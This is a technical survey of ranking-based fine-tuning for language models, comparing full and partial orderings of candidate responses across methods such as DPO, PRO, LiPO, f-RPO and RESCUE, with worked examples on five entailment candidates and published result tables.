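# Ranking-based fine-tuning of language models: partial and full orderings of candidate responses

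## Background: supervised fine-tuning, sequence scores, and full and partial orderings

Ranking-based fine-tuning trains a language model on several candidate responses to the same prompt and a judgement about which are better. Training raises the probability of the better responses relative to the worse ones. Developers usually apply it after or alongside supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. The judgement can come from human labellers, another model, or a rule, such as whether the answer is correct. It is a full ordering if it ranks every pair of candidates and a partial ordering if it leaves some pairs unranked.

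### Five candidates for one prompt

Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Suppose a prompt gives the sentence "A man in a striped shirt is playing a guitar on a stage" and asks whether its relation to "A man is playing an instrument" is entailment, contradiction or neutral. The right label is entailment. There are five responses, each with a short explanation and a label.

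| Candidate | Writer | Label | Sequence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | person | right | −1.4 |
| B | model | right | −1.0 |
| C | model | right | −1.2 |
| D | model | wrong | −0.9 |
| E | model | wrong | −1.6 |

The model being trained ranks responses by their sequence scores, and a higher score means the model finds the response more probable. The scores in the table are invented, but the mix of responses comes from *RESCUE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023). *RESCUE* trained on entailment questions with one human explanation, three responses from the open model Llama-2-7b and one from GPT-3.5-Turbo. A's low rank is also realistic, since human answers in that data were shorter, used less common words and often scored below model answers. D has the highest score in the table, although its answer is wrong.

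### The probability of a response and the SFT loss

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. Since the product is tiny for any response of normal length, the usual quantity is its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

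log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

If A has 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.4, its total log-probability is −28, a chance of less than one in a trillion. Almost any particular sentence is improbable, so these scores are mostly useful for comparing responses.

SFT takes one example response and minimises its negative log-probability:

SFT loss = −log p(y | x), where y is the example response

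With A as the example, the loss is 28, and each training step raises the probability of A's tokens. Because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, other responses must lose some. The loss does not determine which ones, and it falls by the same amount whether the probability comes from B, a right answer, or from D.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *BRIO*, a paper on summarising news articles, that a model with zero SFT loss would give zero probability to every summary except the reference, and that the loss does not rank imperfect summaries against each other. They had BART, a pre-trained summarisation model, generate candidate summaries, and picked the best and worst by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference. BART gave the better one the higher probability in only 54.80% of cases, although the best and worst of a set should be the easiest pair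 to tell apart. Training with a ranking loss raised this to 79.63%. ROUGE is a crude measure of quality, which may account for some of the misrankings, but it is hard to explain a result so close to chance that way.

### Two kinds of sequence score

Training on an ordering requires a score for each response that the model can change. The natural choice is the response's log-probability, but this tends to favour shorter responses because each additional token adds a negative term. Suppose A has 20 tokens, as before, with an average log-probability of −1.4, and B has 30 tokens with an average of −1.0. B's tokens are more probable on average, but its total is −30, below A's −28. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, explain that when the preferred response is longer, the model has to inflate the probability of long sequences to score that response above the other, which may lead to degenerate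 text.

The common remedy is to divide by length, as Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, do:

length-normalised score: s(y) = log p(y | x) / |y|, where |y| is the number of tokens

The scores in the table are of this kind. D's score of −0.9 means that its tokens have a geometric mean probability of about 0.41, while A's score of −1.4 means a geometric mean of about 0.25.

Some methods divide by length raised to a power, so a model's ranking of its candidates depends partly on the power the experimenter picks. Wang and colleagues used a power of 1.0 for human answers and 0.85 for model answers to bring the two sets of scores closer together. A power of 0.85 would change the score of the 30-token B from −1.0 to about −1.67, which puts it below A without any training.

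The other kind of score compares the model with a fixed reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT:

log-ratio score: s(y) = β [log p(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x)]

Here β is a positive constant. The score measures how much training has raised or lowered a response's probability. If training starts from the reference model, every response starts with a score of zero, however probable it is.

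The two scores can disagree about which response ranks higher. Suppose training raises A's total log-probability from −28 to −26 and lowers that of D, also 30 tokens long, from −27 to −28. A now has the higher log-ratio score (2 to D's −1), but D still has the higher length-normalised score (−0.93 to A's −1.3). Such disagreements are common in practice. Meng and colleagues found that, after training with the log-ratio score, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training examples. They regard this as a flaw, since the model generates text from its own probabilities, without a reference model.

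### Losses for a single pair

Given a score and a judgement that one response is better than another, a ranking loss turns the two into something to minimise. The simplest is the hinge ranking loss, here in the form that Yuan and colleagues use:

hinge loss = max(0, s(worse) − s(better))

For the judgement "A is better than D", the loss is −0.9 − (−1.4) = 0.5. Training pushes A's score up and D's down equally until they cross. For "A is better than E", the loss is zero because A already scores higher, so the pair has no effect on training. Yuan and colleagues sum this loss over all ordered pairs of candidates. They note that with only one candidate the method reduces to SFT, since there is nothing to rank.

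Many versions add a margin m inside the bracket, so that the loss is zero only if the better response leads by at least m. With a margin of 0.3, the pair A and E would have a loss of 0.1, because A leads by only 0.2. In BRIO, Liu and colleagues made the margin grow with the distance between two candidates in the ranking. Yuan and colleagues left out the margin, partly because it took time to tune and partly because their results were good without it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes another hinge method, SLiC-HF, which puts a fixed margin on log-probabilities without dividing them by length.

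A second family of losses starts from a model of how judges choose. The Bradley–Terry model supposes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a judge preferring response a to response b depends only on the difference:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b)) = σ(r_a − r_b)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. The model has two outcomes, a win for one side or the other, and no probability left over for a tie.

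One can fit such rewards to a set of judgements by training a separate reward model, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses with high reward. The second step normally includes a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The problem of maximising reward under that penalty has a known solution:

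p(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But the equation can also be read backwards, as a formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log p(y | x) − β log p_ref(y | x) + β log Z(x)

The first two terms are the log-ratio score. The third is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference of two rewards. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, the DPO loss:

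DPO loss = −log σ(s(better) − s(worse)), where s is the log-ratio score

Unlike the hinge loss, the logistic loss still contributes a gradient when a pair is correctly ordered, though the gradient's weight shrinks as the gap widens. For a difference of −0.5, as between A and D in the table, the loss is 0.97 and the gradient has a weight of σ(0.5) = 0.62. For a difference of +0.2, as between A and E, the loss is still 0.60 and the weight is 0.45. Rafailov and colleagues report that this weighting matters and that a version without it could make the model degenerate. They also extend the derivation from pairs to rankings of several responses using the Plackett–Luce model, in which a judge picks the best item, then the best of the remainder, and so on.

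### Full, partial, grouped and top-k orderings

An ordering of candidates is a consistent set of "better than" judgements. No response is better than itself, and if A is better than B and B is better than D, then A is better than D. A full ordering has a judgement for every pair, so n candidates give n(n − 1)/2 ordered pairs, or 10 for five candidates. A partial ordering may have fewer.

Most partial orderings in this field are grouped, meaning that the candidates fall into ranked groups with no order inside a group. An example is A ≻ {B, C} ≻ {D, E}, where ≻ means "better than". The number of ordered pairs is 10, the total number of pairs among five candidates, minus the number of pairs that lie within a group.

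A top-k ranking orders the best k candidates and places the rest below them. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) treat the choice of a single best response as the case k = 1. *How to aggregate Top-lists* (2018) distinguishes these rankings, whose remaining items are implicitly tied at the end, from incomplete rankings, where a missing item is not necessarily worse.

| Ordering | Kind | Ordered pairs | Unordered pairs |
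|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ E | full | 10 | 0 |
| A ≻ {B, C} ≻ {D, E} | grouped | 8 | 2 |
| A ≻ B ≻ {C, D, E} | top-2 | 7 | 3 |
| {A, B, C} ≻ {D, E} | grouped by label | 6 | 4 |
| A ≻ {B, C, D, E} | single best | 4 | 6 |

The number of pairs alone is a poor guide to what an ordering contains. The top-2 ranking has one more pair than the grouping by label, but it doesn't rank C, a right answer, against the wrong answers D and E. Going from 8 pairs to 10 requires someone to decide whether B is better than C and which of the two wrong answers is less bad.

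Some partial orderings cannot be expressed as ranked groups. Suppose a labeller compares only A with B and C with D, and prefers C to D. A is then unordered against both C and D, so any arrangement in ranked groups would add judgements that the labeller never made. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines GraphDPO, a version of DPO that could in principle use any partial ordering, although all the paper's experiments use ranked groups.

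### Why a pair may be unordered

Two candidates may be unordered because they are tied, because they are incomparable, or because nobody compared them. These three cases look the same in a list of ordered pairs, because the pair is missing in each.

A tie is a judgement that B and C are equally good. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws on a 1967 account by Rao and Kupper, in which judges declare a tie when the difference falls below their threshold of perception. Such ties are not transitive. B may be indistinguishable from C, and C from a sixth response F, while B is noticeably better than F. Ranked groups do not allow for this, so they are an idealisation even when every unordered pair is a tie.

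Two responses are incomparable, rather than tied, when neither is better but they are not equally good. For example, B's explanation may be clearer and C's more thorough, with neither advantage outweighing the other. *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* observes that ranked groups treat all such pairs as ties. Philosophers distinguish the two cases with the small improvement argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Incommensurable Values*. (The encyclopedia calls such pairs "incommensurable" and keeps "incomparable" for a narrower case.) Suppose a minor slip in C is corrected, making C slightly better than before. If B and C had been exactly equal, the new C would be better than B, so if a judge still finds neither better, they were not equal. Not everyone accepts this test. The judge may not know enough about the two responses,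 or "better" may be too vague to settle the case. A judge would also give the same verdict if the improvement were too small to notice. These explanations would be hard to rule out with real labellers.

Some pairs are left uncompared because the labelling budget is limited, so a missing comparison gives no information about the two responses. Five candidates make 10 pairs, and ten make 45. Some of the missing judgements follow from the others by transitivity, and a labeller could in principle supply the rest.

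The distinction matters for training because a tie is evidence that two scores should be close. Chen and colleagues build losses that draw the scores of tied responses together. The same loss would be unwarranted for a pair that nobody judged, and at least doubtful for an incomparable one. GraphDPO is more cautious and leaves direct comparisons between unordered responses out of its loss. Liu and colleagues mention two programs that pass different tests at the same overall rate; they put both in one group, so neither is pushed above the other. This avoids inventing an order but ignores the evidence a real tie would provide. The pass rate also orders some programs that a stricter judge might call incomparable, such as one that passes three tests and another that fails those three but passes a fourth.

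Researchers disagree about how much of an ordering to train on. The argument for full orderings is that they keep more information. Tang and Feng, whose own method uses single-best and top-k choices, object that reducing rankings to pairs discards much of what annotators supplied. Wang and colleagues argue for partial orderings that keep only the clear-cut differences, because people find it hard to agree on a perfect order. Others use only the best response or one pair per prompt. In some of their experiments, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses, scored them with a separate model, and kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Choosing between these positions requires knowing how reliable the finer distinctions are, whether losses that leave pairs unordered train better models, and how much weight a ranking loss should have relative to SFT.

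## The case for training on full rankings

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, give a practical reason why human preference data often comes as ranked lists: a labeller who ranks several responses has to read the prompt only once. A full ranking of five responses contains ten comparisons, and training on only the best and worst responses discards nine that someone has already paid for. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, criticise methods that use every comparison but usually split the ranking into separate pairs, because these methods don't train the model on how a response ranks among all the others.

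The count of ten is somewhat too high, because A ≻ B and B ≻ C already imply A ≻ C. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) notes that if judges follow the Plackett–Luce model, only comparisons that share no response are sure to be independent. Five candidates give only two such comparisons. Bits are perhaps a fairer measure. There are 120 ways to order five candidates, so a full ranking carries at most log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits. Naming the best of the five carries at most 2.3 bits, and a single comparison at most 1. A full ranking could therefore carry about three times as much information as a choice of the best, if the lower places are as reliable as the top one.

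### The Plackett–Luce loss

The usual way to train on a ranking as a whole is to ask how probable it is under the Plackett–Luce model. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining response, and each response's chance of being chosen is proportional to the exponential of its score:

P(A is best) = exp(s_A) / [exp(s_A) + exp(s_B) + exp(s_C) + exp(s_D) + exp(s_E)]

Once A is chosen, the same rule applies to the remaining four, and so on. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of these choices, and the loss is its negative logarithm. If y₁ is the best response and yₙ the worst:

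Plackett–Luce loss = −Σₖ log [exp(s(yₖ)) / Σⱼ≥ₖ exp(s(yⱼ))], for k = 1 to n − 1

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. The following calculation is for the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ E of the five entailment candidates, whose scores are −1.4, −1.0, −1.2, −0.9 and −1.6.

| Choice | Still in the list | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D, E | 0.162 | 1.82 |
| B | B, C, D, E | 0.288 | 1.24 |
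| C | C, D, E | 0.331 | 1.11 |
| D | D, E | 0.668 | 0.40 |
| Whole ranking | | 0.010 | 4.57 |

A model that assigned equal probability to all 120 orders would have a loss of 4.79, so this model is barely better than chance. The largest share of its loss, about 40%, comes from A, which the labeller ranks first and the model ranks fourth.

Now suppose a second labeller disagrees only on the two close calls, and ranks the candidates A ≻ C ≻ B ≻ E ≻ D. The loss rises to 5.35. Swapping B and C, the two right answers from models, adds only 0.07. Swapping the two wrong answers adds the other 0.70, because the model scores D well above E. Which wrong answer is less bad may be the judgement in the list that matters least to a user, but the loss cannot account for that.

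Treating the ten comparisons as separate events and multiplying their Bradley–Terry probabilities makes the first ranking about ten times less likely than it is under the Plackett–Luce model, because the product counts overlapping evidence more than once. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares fitting whole rankings with fitting all the pairs, assuming that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the true reward is a linear function of known features. Under those assumptions, both methods converge on the true reward, but the estimate from whole rankings has a smaller variance when there is a lot of data. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) reports simulations in which breaking rankings into pairs also led to larger errors. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model,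 used the pairwise method.

These results are about how to count the comparisons, since both estimators use all of them. They also depend on the rankings coming from a Plackett–Luce process. That is uncertain for human rankings and doubtful for rankings made by sorting reward-model scores, because the same scores always give the same order.

### Preference Ranking Optimization

Song and colleagues applied this loss directly to a language model, using the length-normalised score, and called the method Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO). They describe it as a series of contrasts between each response and those ranked below it, starting with A against B, C, D and E, then B against C, D and E. They add an SFT loss on the top response to keep the text fluent.

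They also saw the problem with close calls. If the second response is only slightly worse than the first and the last is much worse, it makes little sense to penalise both in the same way. Their remedy uses the scores r of a separate reward model. In the contrast for response k, they divide the sequence score of each lower response i by a temperature:

Tᵢ = 1 / (r(yₖ) − r(yᵢ))

The score of response k gets the smallest of these temperatures. Dividing by Tᵢ is the same as multiplying by the reward gap, so a small gap means a weak push on the lower response's score. For example, when B is contrasted with C, D and E, the reward model might put C 0.1 below B, and D and E both 2 below. Without the temperatures, the gradient lowers C's score with a weight of 0.24 and D's with a weight of 0.32. With them, the weights are 0.07 and 0.27. As the gap approaches zero, the push disappears, so PRO comes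 close to leaving a tied pair unordered.

The experiments used LLaMA-7B and Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which human annotators compared pairs of conversations for helpfulness or harmlessness. To get lists of three, Song and colleagues added a response from either Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model, or ChatGPT. They sorted each list with a reward model, so humans ranked only the original pairs. A second reward model scored the trained models' answers on a scale up to 100.

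| Training method | Human pairs | Lists of 3, with Alpaca | Lists of 3, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best response | 48.83 | 57.66 | 63.83 |
| RRHF (hinge loss on all pairs) | 52.25 | 55.39 | 63.12 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |

PRO does best in two of the three settings, while DPO is slightly ahead of it with Alpaca's responses. With ChatGPT's responses, PRO almost matches ChatGPT's own score of 68.48. It's hard to tell how much of this is due to ranking. PRO already leads DPO by 2.6 points when trained on pairs, which offer no longer ranking to learn from, so that lead must come from something else in the method, such as the SFT term or the length-normalised score. Plain SFT on the top response of each list gained 8.8 points from the extra Alpaca candidate and 15.0 from the ChatGPT one, more than PRO gained in either case. A large part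 of the benefit of a longer list therefore seems to come from having a better top response.

Song and colleagues also asked three annotators to compare PRO's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. The annotators called 56% of the comparisons ties, favoured PRO in 22.5%, and favoured the dataset's response in 21.25%. With GPT-4 as the judge, PRO led by more, 55% to 41%. This version of PRO was trained only on pairs, so these results don't show whether training on longer rankings helps.

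Song and colleagues extended the lists to four and five responses, again sorting them with a reward model. Longer lists generally gave better results. Adding more than one response from Alpaca helped little, but each added response from ChatGPT brought a further gain. Variety also helped. In lists of four, adding one response from Alpaca and one from the weaker model Curie worked better than adding two from Alpaca. They suggest that bad examples teach the model what to avoid.

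Two other things changed with the list length, however. A longer list is more likely to contain an excellent response, as with the lists of three. The weight on the SFT loss also rose, from 0.05 for pairs to 0.8 for lists of five, because it was set to 0.05(l − 1)², where l is the list length.

The most direct evidence on the lower ranks comes from an experiment that kept only the first contrast in the loss, the best response against the rest. The reward fell from 58.72 to 58.11 with Alpaca candidates and from 67.97 to 67.75 with ChatGPT candidates. Song and colleagues take this as confirmation that the full loss works better, but the drops are small. Removing the temperature instead raised the reward with ChatGPT candidates by 0.43, about twice the drop from removing the lower contrasts, which gives a rough idea of how much the reward can change for reasons unrelated to the lower ranks.

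However, this was a weak test of the lower ranks because Song and colleagues report the experiment only for lists of three. In a list of three, the first contrast covers two of the three pairs and leaves out only the comparison between the two losing responses. In a list of five, it would leave out six of the ten pairs. The result therefore suggests that the order of two losing responses adds little, but it leaves open whether the same is true of a long list with several good responses. *STAIF* (2026), a method for teaching models to follow complex instructions, uses only the first Plackett–Luce factor and leaves the rest of the list unranked.

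### Weighting pairs by what a swap would cost

LiPO, from researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, keeps the whole list but drops the Plackett–Luce loss. Liu and colleagues object that this loss uses the order of the responses but ignores how far apart they are in quality. Three responses with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 produce the same loss as three with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The loss also forces an order on ties, which are common in ranking data.

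They turned to the field of learning to rank, which trains search engines to order documents, and borrowed an objective called LambdaLoss. It is the DPO loss summed over all ordered pairs, with a weight on each pair:

LambdaLoss = Σ Δᵢⱼ · log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))), over all pairs in which i has the higher label

Δᵢⱼ = |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| · |1/Dᵢ − 1/Dⱼ|

Here Gᵢ = 2^ψᵢ − 1 is the gain from a response whose quality label ψᵢ is between 0 and 1. Dᵢ = log(1 + τᵢ) is a discount that grows with τᵢ, the response's current position in the model's ranking. A pair gets a large weight if the two labels are far apart and swapping the two responses would change the top of the model's ranking.

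Suppose the labels for A to E are 0.9, 0.7, 0.65, 0.2 and 0.15, and the model's current order is D, B, C, A, E. With logarithms to base 2, the pair A and D gets a weight of 0.41, since a good response is in fourth place and a bad one is first. The pair D and E gets only 0.024, and B and C get 0.007, so these two close pairs have little effect on training. In this respect, LiPO is more like training on the partial ordering A ≻ {B, C} ≻ {D, E} than its description as a listwise method suggests, although it needs reliable numerical labels to work this way.

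Liu and colleagues trained T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer as an assistant in the HH dialogues. They sampled eight responses per prompt, compared every pair with a reward model, and labelled each response with its average probability of winning. They also ran a smaller test on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations with responses ranked by people, using only prompts with exactly three responses. The table shows win rates against the response used as the SFT target, with PaLM 2 as the judge.

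| Test | DPO on all pairs | Plackett–Luce | LiPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, judge model | 67.09% | 67.13% | 68.26% |
| HH dialogues, judge model | 44.80% | 43.25% | 47.90% |
| Reddit summaries, chosen as best by human raters | 19% | 16% | 40% |
| HH dialogues, chosen as best by human raters | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| OpenAssistant, judge model | 25.48% | 23.54% | 27.10% |

LiPO comes first in all of these results, and the most convincing is the human raters' preference for its summaries. The OpenAssistant figures are much less convincing because they come from only 155 validation prompts, and LiPO's lead over DPO amounts to two or three of them. Unfortunately, this was the only test with human rankings of more than two responses.

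The comparison between the middle columns matters more for the theory. Given the same lists of eight, the Plackett–Luce loss did no better than DPO trained on all the pairs, and it did slightly worse on the HH dialogues, so the statistical advantage that Zhu and colleagues proved does not show up here. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the loss ignoring label values, and the use of a reward model to produce the order may also have contributed. Most of the losses did improve when the lists went beyond two responses, though only LiPO kept improving steadily as they grew.

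Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, took the same idea further and trained on a measure of ranking quality itself. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) adds up the gains of the responses, each divided by the discount for its position, and then divides the total by the highest that any order could reach:

NDCG = (Σ Gᵢ/Dᵢ) / (the same sum for the ideal order)

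With the labels above, the model's order D, B, C, A, E has an NDCG of 0.75. Swapping A and D gives the ideal order and raises the NDCG to 1. Then swapping B and C would lower it by only 0.004.

NDCG is hard to train on directly because it changes only when two responses swap places, so it has no useful gradient. Zhao and colleagues replace the sort with a soft version, in which each response has a probability of occupying each position, and adjust the probabilities so that each response's sum to one. They argue that this fits the aim better than DPO does. A DPO loss below log 2 on a single pair means that the order is right, but the average loss over a list can be below log 2 while some pairs are still in the wrong order, because large margins on easy pairs offset the errors.

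Zhao, Wang and Yin used a reward model, ArmoRM, to rank the responses in their experiments. For each prompt they took eight responses: the two that ArmoRM scored highest, the two it scored lowest, and four chosen at random from the rest. An earlier version of their paper, *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (2024), gives results for Mistral-7B that separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of a better loss. The results are win rates against the SFT model, averaged over two reward-model tests and two benchmarks judged by GPT-4.

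| Loss | Comparisons used | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | best against worst | 67.38% |
| DPO | best against each of the others | 79.23% |
| DPO | all pairs | 78.25% |
| Plackett–Luce | whole list | 79.35% |
| LambdaLoss | all pairs, weighted | 80.71% |
| Soft NDCG | whole list | 80.85% |

Training on seven pairs instead of one added almost 12 points. Also ranking the seven losing responses against each other changed the result by −1 to +1.6 points, depending on the loss function. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a wide range of worse responses matters more than a wide range of better ones. On the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B, the differences were slight, with results ranging from 57.1% for a single pair to 60.2% for soft NDCG.

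One of their experiments supports including the lower ranks. When they counted only the top four of the eight positions, Qwen2-0.5B's win rate on one of the reward-model tests fell from 64.25% to 61.92%. In another experiment, making the soft sort follow true NDCG more closely tended to make the trained model worse. They think this may be because several responses in a list are good and have similar labels, and forcing them into an exact order lowers the probability of some of them.

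### Ranked distributions: f-RPO

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, repeat the objection that splitting a ranking into pairs is statistically wasteful. Their method, f-RPO, builds an "aligned" and an "unaligned" probability distribution from the ranking and trains the model to tell them apart, rather than comparing responses directly.

To draw from the aligned distribution, pick a rank i with probability proportional to k − i, where k is the length of the list, and take the response at that rank. To draw from the unaligned one, pick i in the same way, then a lower rank j with probability proportional to j − i, and take the response at j. High-ranked responses thus turn up mostly in the aligned distribution and low-ranked ones mostly in the unaligned. For five candidates the shares are:

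| Response | Aligned share | Unaligned share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.04 | +0.26 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.13 | +0.07 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| E | 0 | 0.54 | −0.54 |

The loss depends on which measure of the distance between distributions, or divergence, the experimenter picks. With total variation it has a simple form:

f-RPO loss = −½ Σ (aligned share − unaligned share) · σ(s), where s is the log-ratio score

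The last column of the table is therefore the weight with which training raises or lowers each response. Training barely changes C, the middle response. It pushes hardest on the worst response, whereas LiPO's discount emphasizes the top of the list. Haldar and colleagues prove that if the model is flexible enough to reach the optimum, the log-ratio scores there never contradict the true order.

The experiments used prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection, with five responses to each prompt from models chosen to differ in ability. A reward model, Skywork, ranked the responses. GPT-4.1-mini then judged the trained models' answers against those of the untrained base model. The baselines were the Plackett–Luce version of DPO and a method by Tang and Feng that uses a Mallows model, which is based on distances between rankings.

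| Base model | f-RPO, total variation | f-RPO, reverse KL | Mallows | Plackett–Luce DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 81.24% | 70.10% | 58.80% | 56.50% |
| Gemma 2B | 65.84% | 69.13% | 61.73% | 51.30% |
| Llama 3B | 94.84% | 88.26% | 83.16% | 68.91% |
| Llama 8B | 55.27% | 51.18% | 50.80% | 48.57% |

These are large gains for the smaller models, and they suggest that the choice among losses for full rankings matters considerably. They don't show that full rankings beat pairs, because the table includes no pairwise method. Haldar and colleagues made that comparison using the Spearman correlation between the model's scores and the reward model's ranking of five held-out candidates, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. With the same number of training steps, the correlation for Qwen 7B was 0.439 before training, 0.448 after pairwise DPO, 0.453 after Plackett–Luce DPO and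 0.486 after f-RPO with total variation. Plackett–Luce DPO beat pairwise DPO at each of three model sizes, but only by a small margin.

A model can also improve its correlation without getting better at picking the best response. Qwen 7B trained using f-RPO with total variation gave the top-ranked candidate the highest score in 28.4% of cases, compared with 29.3% for the untrained model. This may be because the weakest of the five generators produced the lowest-ranked response about 80% of the time before filtering, so a model could improve its correlation considerably just by learning to recognise that generator's answers. A loss that pushes hardest on the bottom of the list would teach this well.

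Because of how Haldar and colleagues filtered their data, the experiment does not test whether to trust the order of near-equal responses, which is the main point in dispute. Of 3,854 complete lists, 444 contained an exact tie. They removed these, along with every list in which two neighbouring responses were less than 0.5 apart in reward, and trained only on the remaining 2,279, for which a full ranking was easy to defend.

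Wu, Qian and Liu (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, keep uncertain rankings and change the loss instead. To allow for the possibility that the observed order is wrong, they add a correction to the Plackett–Luce loss based on the worst possible order, the one with the highest loss. This is the model's own ranking reversed, so they don't need to search every possible order, of which there are 3.6 million for ten responses. Given the scores of the five entailment candidates, the worst order is E ≻ A ≻ C ≻ B ≻ D, with a loss of 5.72. In their experiments, the correction largely preserved performance when the labels were clean and improved it when they were noisy. The method protects against a mistaken ranking but still assumes that a correct one exists.

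Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, question that supposition, though they also object to pairs. UltraFeedback rates each response separately on several criteria, and the ratings often conflict, so a single ranking hides the conflict. They train on a weighted mixture of preference distributions over the list, one for each criterion, and vary the weights during training. Across six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the method averaged 63.26% against DPO's 58.44% on Llama 3-8B, and 61.49% against 60.52% on Qwen2 7B. Their target assigns each response a probability, so two equally good responses can have equal probabilities, and training can use the whole list without a strict order.

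## The case for partial orderings

A full ranking includes pairs on which careful judges disagree. Advocates of partial orderings would skip those pairs and train only on the clear differences. *RESCUE* (Wang et al., 2024), which appeared at a student workshop of the ACL computational linguistics conference, makes this case. It cites the Llama 2 developers' observation that even human labellers struggle to choose between two similar responses, and that the choice often depends on subjective judgement and small details.

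Suppose a labeller ranks the five entailment candidates with hypothetical accuracies of 95% on the eight pairs that A ≻ {B, C} ≻ {D, E} orders and 55% on the two pairs it leaves open. On average, the partial ordering would contain 7.6 right judgements and 0.4 wrong ones. Ranking the other two pairs would add 1.1 right judgements and 0.9 wrong ones, more than tripling the number of errors to 1.3.

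PRO's temperatures and LiPO's pair weights deal with the same problem by giving close pairs less influence, but they need numerical scores that distinguish small gaps from large ones. A partial ordering needs only categories, such as right and wrong, which are often easy to obtain. For entailment, Wang and colleagues needed no preference judgements, because the dataset already gives the right label for each example and a program can check each response against it.

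### The five orderings in RESCUE

Wang and colleagues compare three partial orderings with two full ones.

| Ordering | Rule | On the five candidates | Ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human first | The human answer beats every model answer | A ≻ {B, C, D, E} | 4 |
| Correct label first | Right labels beat wrong labels, whoever wrote them | {A, B, C} ≻ {D, E} | 6 |
| Hybrid | The human answer, then right model answers, then wrong ones | A ≻ {B, C} ≻ {D, E} | 8 |
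| Similarity | Closeness of meaning to the human answer | A full ranking with A first | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5-Turbo ranks the responses | Any full ranking | 10 |

The similarity ranking turns each response into a vector and sorts the responses by their cosine similarity to the human answer. The human answer matches itself perfectly, so it should always come first. For the GPT-3.5 ranking, Wang and colleagues instructed the model to favour responses with the same label as the human answer, but the model had to identify those responses itself.

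The responses are ranked by label because a right label usually comes with a sound explanation. That assumption seems reasonable, but the rule doesn't distinguish between right answers with good explanations and those with bad ones. It also yields fewer pairs on easy prompts. If k of the five responses have the right label, there are k(5 − k) ordered pairs, which is six when two or three responses are right, four when one or four are, and none when all five are.

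The rule that human answers come first is harder to defend. In one of the paper's examples, the premise describes people in unusual striped clothing, and the hypothesis is that some people are wearing unusual clothing. The human explanation is "Unusual clothing and striped clothing could be the same", and a model's is "The hypothesis is a direct restatement of the premise". Both have the right label. The hybrid ordering ranks the human's explanation higher, but many readers would prefer the model's or call it a tie. This looks like the kind of close call that a partial ordering should leave out.

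### The form of the ranking loss

RESCUE adds a ranking loss, with a weight α, to the SFT loss on the human answer. The paper and its first version, *RRescue* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), both print the ranking loss in this form, where s is the length-normalised score and E is an average over ordered pairs:

ranking loss as printed = −E[max(0, s(better) − s(worse))]

This loss can't be right. A should beat D but scores 0.5 lower, so the maximum is zero and the model's worst mistake has no effect on training. A already beats E by 0.2, which gives a loss of −0.2, and training could keep lowering it without limit by widening the gap. Dropping the minus sign doesn't help, because the loss would then penalise A for beating E and still be zero for the mistake with D.

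The hinge loss of Yuan and colleagues works because it has no minus sign in front and subtracts the better score from the worse one. Replacing "max" with "min" in the printed formula gives the same loss, so the "max" may be a slip. The rest of Wang and colleagues' paper fits the hinge loss. For example, they explain that the low scores of human answers cause many violations and therefore many updates to the model, which is only true of a loss that acts on wrongly ordered pairs.

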